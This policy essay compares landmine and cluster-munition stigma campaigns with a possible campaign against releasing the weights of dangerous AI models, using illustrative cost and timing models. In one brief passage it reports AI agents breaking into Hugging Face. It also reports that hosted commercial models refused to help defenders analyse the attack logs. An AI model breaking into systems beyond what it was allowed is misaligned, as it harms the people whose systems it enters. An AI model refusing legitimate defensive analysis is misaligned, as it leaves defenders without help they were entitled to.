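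In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave the CCW. They put the critical mass for a new norm at about a third of all states, and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions. The roughly 100 states now in support exceed that threshold. Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider talks outside the CCW, and Uppsala University (2026) sees a hopeful precedent in the coalition that left it in 2007 over cluster munitions. Until a similar coalition writes a treaty on AI weapons, we cannot examine its effect on outsiders as we can with the mine ban.

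### Victims, a clear line and a known offender

A campaign against dangerous releases would face a similar problem with victims. It is clear that a mine caused a mine injury, but a hospital whose files have been encrypted by criminals may never learn which AI model helped the criminals, or whether they would have succeeded without it. CrowdStrike's report of attacks that used DeepSeek's model is the kind of evidence campaigners would need, but a count of hacked organisations is less moving than a survivor who speaks at a meeting. If the danger were that someone could create an epidemic with a model's help, campaigners would want to succeed before there were any victims.

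Campaigners might not need many victims. In 1995 the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before armies had brought them into general use. Rosert and Sauer explain that although the weapon was unfamiliar, everyone can imagine going blind. The Red Cross held four expert meetings and relied on persuasion more than public shaming, and the United States went from opposing the ban to leading support for it. An epidemic is just as easy to imagine, but experts would argue about whether a particular set of model weights made one more likely, whereas a laser's ability to blind was easy to establish.

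Publishing a model's weights is a much clearer act than making a weapon autonomous, because the file is either available for download or it isn't. Campaigners could easily prove that a company had published a model. Showing that the release was wrong would be harder, because danger varies by degree and depends on who can use the model. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. Most people who can download it therefore can't run it themselves, though someone may later make a smaller version.

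The company's identity would seldom be in doubt, because AI companies put their names on their models to get credit for them. Armies, by contrast, deny laying mines, and researchers have to piece the evidence together. Responsibility becomes less clear after a model is released, when one person may remove the safeguards and another may carry out the attack. It is even less clear after a leak, because the developer never chose to release the weights and the thief who published them may be anonymous.

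### What a developer would give up

Textron and Hanwha gave up small parts of large businesses, whereas publishing weights is central to how a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot attracts users. According to Commey, a developer can gain when many people adopt its model, when the model undercuts a rival's paid product, or when its technology becomes a standard, while strangers suffer the harm from any misuse. National ambition adds to the value of AI models, as it never did for mines and cluster munitions. FIIA observes that leaders of great powers often treat AI as an arms race and fear that falling behind would weaken their status.

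Open models also help legitimate users, including victims of attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack. According to Commey, those models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. One incident can't establish that open models help defenders overall, but it would make it harder for a campaigner to present such releases as disgraceful.

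A developer that gives up publishing a model can instead offer it as a hosted service, limit access to verified users, or publish a less capable version. In this respect campaigners would have an easier task than they did with mines, because an army that replaced mines with cluster shells or remote-controlled charges had to buy new equipment. But hosting takes computing power, which Moonshot was short of when it released Kimi K3.

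Attackers have substitutes too, which makes a campaign harder. If they can download a similar model from someone else, a company that gives in to pressure loses business without protecting anybody.

### An example with invented numbers

The last point of comparison is whether anyone can punish the developer. Treaty members and their pension funds had some influence over arms makers. A developer outside any agreement has to consider at least five audiences: the sites that host its files, its foreign customers, its investors, its staff and its home government. In simplified form, it publishes if

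*B* > *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*₅*c*₅

where *B* is what it gains compared with its best alternative, *p* is the chance that an audience punishes it for the release, and *c* is what that punishment would cost.

The figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars. Both developers would gain 100 from publishing.

| Audience | Firm with foreign customers | State-backed laboratory with none |
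|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | 20% × 20 = 4 | 20% × 5 = 1 |
| Foreign customers | 30% × 250 = 75 | 0 |
| Investors | 20% × 100 = 20 | 0 |
| Staff | 10% × 50 = 5 | 5% × 40 = 2 |
| Home government | 5% × 200 = 10 | 5% × 200 = 10 |
| **Expected cost** | **114** | **13** |
| **Decision** | Withhold | Publish |

The firm withholds the model mainly because it fears losing foreign customers. A small fall in the chance that they punish it, from 30 to 24 per cent, would lower its expected cost to 99, and it would publish. Foreign condemnation barely affects the laboratory. Doubling the chance that hosting sites and staff punish it would raise its expected cost only from 13 to 16. If its home government became 50 per cent likely to punish it, the expected cost would reach 103 and it would withhold the model. The behaviour of Chinese developers after Beijing proposed export controls is at least consistent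 with this.

The calculation should include only punishment that the release itself causes, so it excludes the sanctions that American officials threatened against Moonshot. Condemnation can also backfire, because the home government may reward a national champion for standing up to foreign critics, and that government's entry in the table would then be a benefit.

Punishing an army for laying mines may stop it from laying more, but a developer can't take back model weights it has published. The threat of punishment therefore has to be credible before the first dangerous release.

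*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists conditions under which sensible actors end up with a result they all dislike. One is that each actor gains more by breaking ranks than by showing restraint, whatever the others do, and another is that nobody can enforce an agreement. The paper considers AI governance to meet all the conditions. A stigma could remove the first condition if the expected punishment for publishing a model exceeded the gain, and publication is at least easy to detect. The paper seems too pessimistic about some companies, since one with a large cloud business may earn more by keeping its best model closed.

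Foreign customers would have more influence if their governments acted together. A LessWrong post by eva b introduces a proposal for middle powers to make a binding agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, even if the superpowers don't cooperate at first. According to the proposal, middle powers can't by themselves force a superpower to stop. They could still threaten to close their markets to a company that published a dangerous model. That threat would worry the firm in the example but not the laboratory.

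### What partial success buys

When an army stops laying mines, fewer people step on them, even if other armies continue. If five of ten similar armies stop, the number of new victims should fall by roughly half. By contrast, a single release by one developer can make a dangerous capability available to everyone with the hardware to run it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers can build a dangerous model and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If a campaign halved each developer's chance, the overall chance would still be 65 per cent. With only two capable developers, the same campaign would reduce the overall chance from 36 to 19 per cent. Stigma is therefore most useful early, while few developers can build such a model.

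This comparison slightly understates the value of partial success. Later models may be cheaper to run or easier to misuse, so preventing a second or third release can still spare people harm. But a campaign that persuades nine developers out of ten might achieve very little if the tenth publishes an equally capable model.

### Whether delay gives defenders time

Supporters of restraint can reply that even a temporary delay is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to fix software or prepare for attacks. Staged releases have precedents. For example, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019.

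Commey sets out what such a delay would have to achieve. Selected defenders get the model first and the public gets it later. The delay gives them a head start only if they finish installing their protections before attackers find an equivalent model and before the public release. If the waiting times are random, with a constant chance of success at every moment, the probability that defenders win this race is

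*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the delay in years.

Suppose defenders need six months on average (*μ* = 2, an invented figure) and attackers need a little over a year (Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95).

| Delay before public release | Chance that defenders finish in time |
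|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 64% |
| No public release | 68% |

With a six-month delay, cutting the defenders' average time to three months would raise their chance from 52 to 74 per cent, a bigger improvement than doubling the delay. If attackers needed only three months to find a substitute, a year's delay would succeed just 33 per cent of the time. A campaign that delays attackers without helping defenders use the time may therefore achieve little.

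Withholding a model from everyone can hurt defenders more than determined attackers. In Commey's illustration, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years to obtain an equivalent, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years because they are less able to steal one or get around restrictions. Immediate release would have raised the chance of having the capability by the end of the first year by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

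Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish. Casual criminals with no other source would gain almost the full capability, and nobody can recall published copies. The waiting times are also assumptions, because nobody has measured how long different attackers and defenders take to get a usable model. AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models compares release dates, so it doesn't measure this.

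### What a campaign would need

Campaigners would first need a danger threshold that others could test. They could define it by what a model lets people do that existing tools don't, measured after testers have tried to remove the model's safeguards. For example, a model might cross the threshold if it could reliably complete a specified attack on a well-defended simulated network. The size limits in China's draft export rules are easier to check, but a smaller model can be more dangerous than a large one.

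A fair threshold would also account for what is already available. Commey argues that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers can easily replace one of them. New foreign releases or lower running costs should also prompt another review. This makes sense, but campaigners would often have to argue that weights should not be released yet, which is a more awkward message than saying that mines should never be used.

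The testing would have to be independent. Uppsala University warns that military AI could end up like biological weapons, where governments sign treaties, reporting stays voluntary and "nobody verifies anything". British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, so a developer doesn't always have to join an agreement for its model to be tested. But their governments compete with China, and a Chinese developer could dismiss an unfavourable result as political. Findings from evaluators in several countries, including China, would be harder to dismiss.

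Testing a hosted service also can't fully show what users might do with the model once they can retrain it. Campaigners could respond by demanding that no company publish the weights of a leading model until outsiders have tested them. This demand would resemble Rosert and Sauer's advice to demand human control instead of banning an ill-defined weapon. A company's refusal to allow the test would then be a visible fault, much easier to condemn than a disputed level of danger.

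*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) suggested staged releases and safety reviews before publication as possible norms, but warned that open-source developers might ignore them. A campaign would need customers and investors to ask for the test results, as investors once asked ST Engineering about cluster munitions.

The campaign would also have to say clearly and publicly that ordinary open models are exempt. It could publish a list of models that had passed and praise the companies that submitted them. Without an exemption, researchers, small businesses and many security experts would turn against the campaign, with good reason.

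### The risk to harmless releases

Even a careful exemption might fail, because a company lawyer who hears that open models are dangerous may forbid all of them rather than read a test report. A nervous investor may do the same. Those harmed would include people who can't afford a hosted service or can't send their data to one. Some critics would welcome a broad stigma, since Miller's proposal was aimed at AI researchers in general. Closed developers might also encourage the confusion. Commey notes that a laboratory that profits from controlled access may want more restriction than is good for society.

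The weapons campaigns offer some reassurance that stigma against one kind of weapon need not spread to similar ones. Armies kept antivehicle mines and Claymores despite the stigma against antipersonnel mines, and treaty members still make shells that the cluster convention excludes from its ban. But those distinctions depend on how a weapon works, which an expert can determine by examining it. Two files of model weights look much the same, so the public would have to trust tests to distinguish a prohibited model from a permitted one.

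Tests can also mislead, as they did with the M85 submunition. After a campaign exempted a model, users might find a dangerous ability that evaluators had missed.
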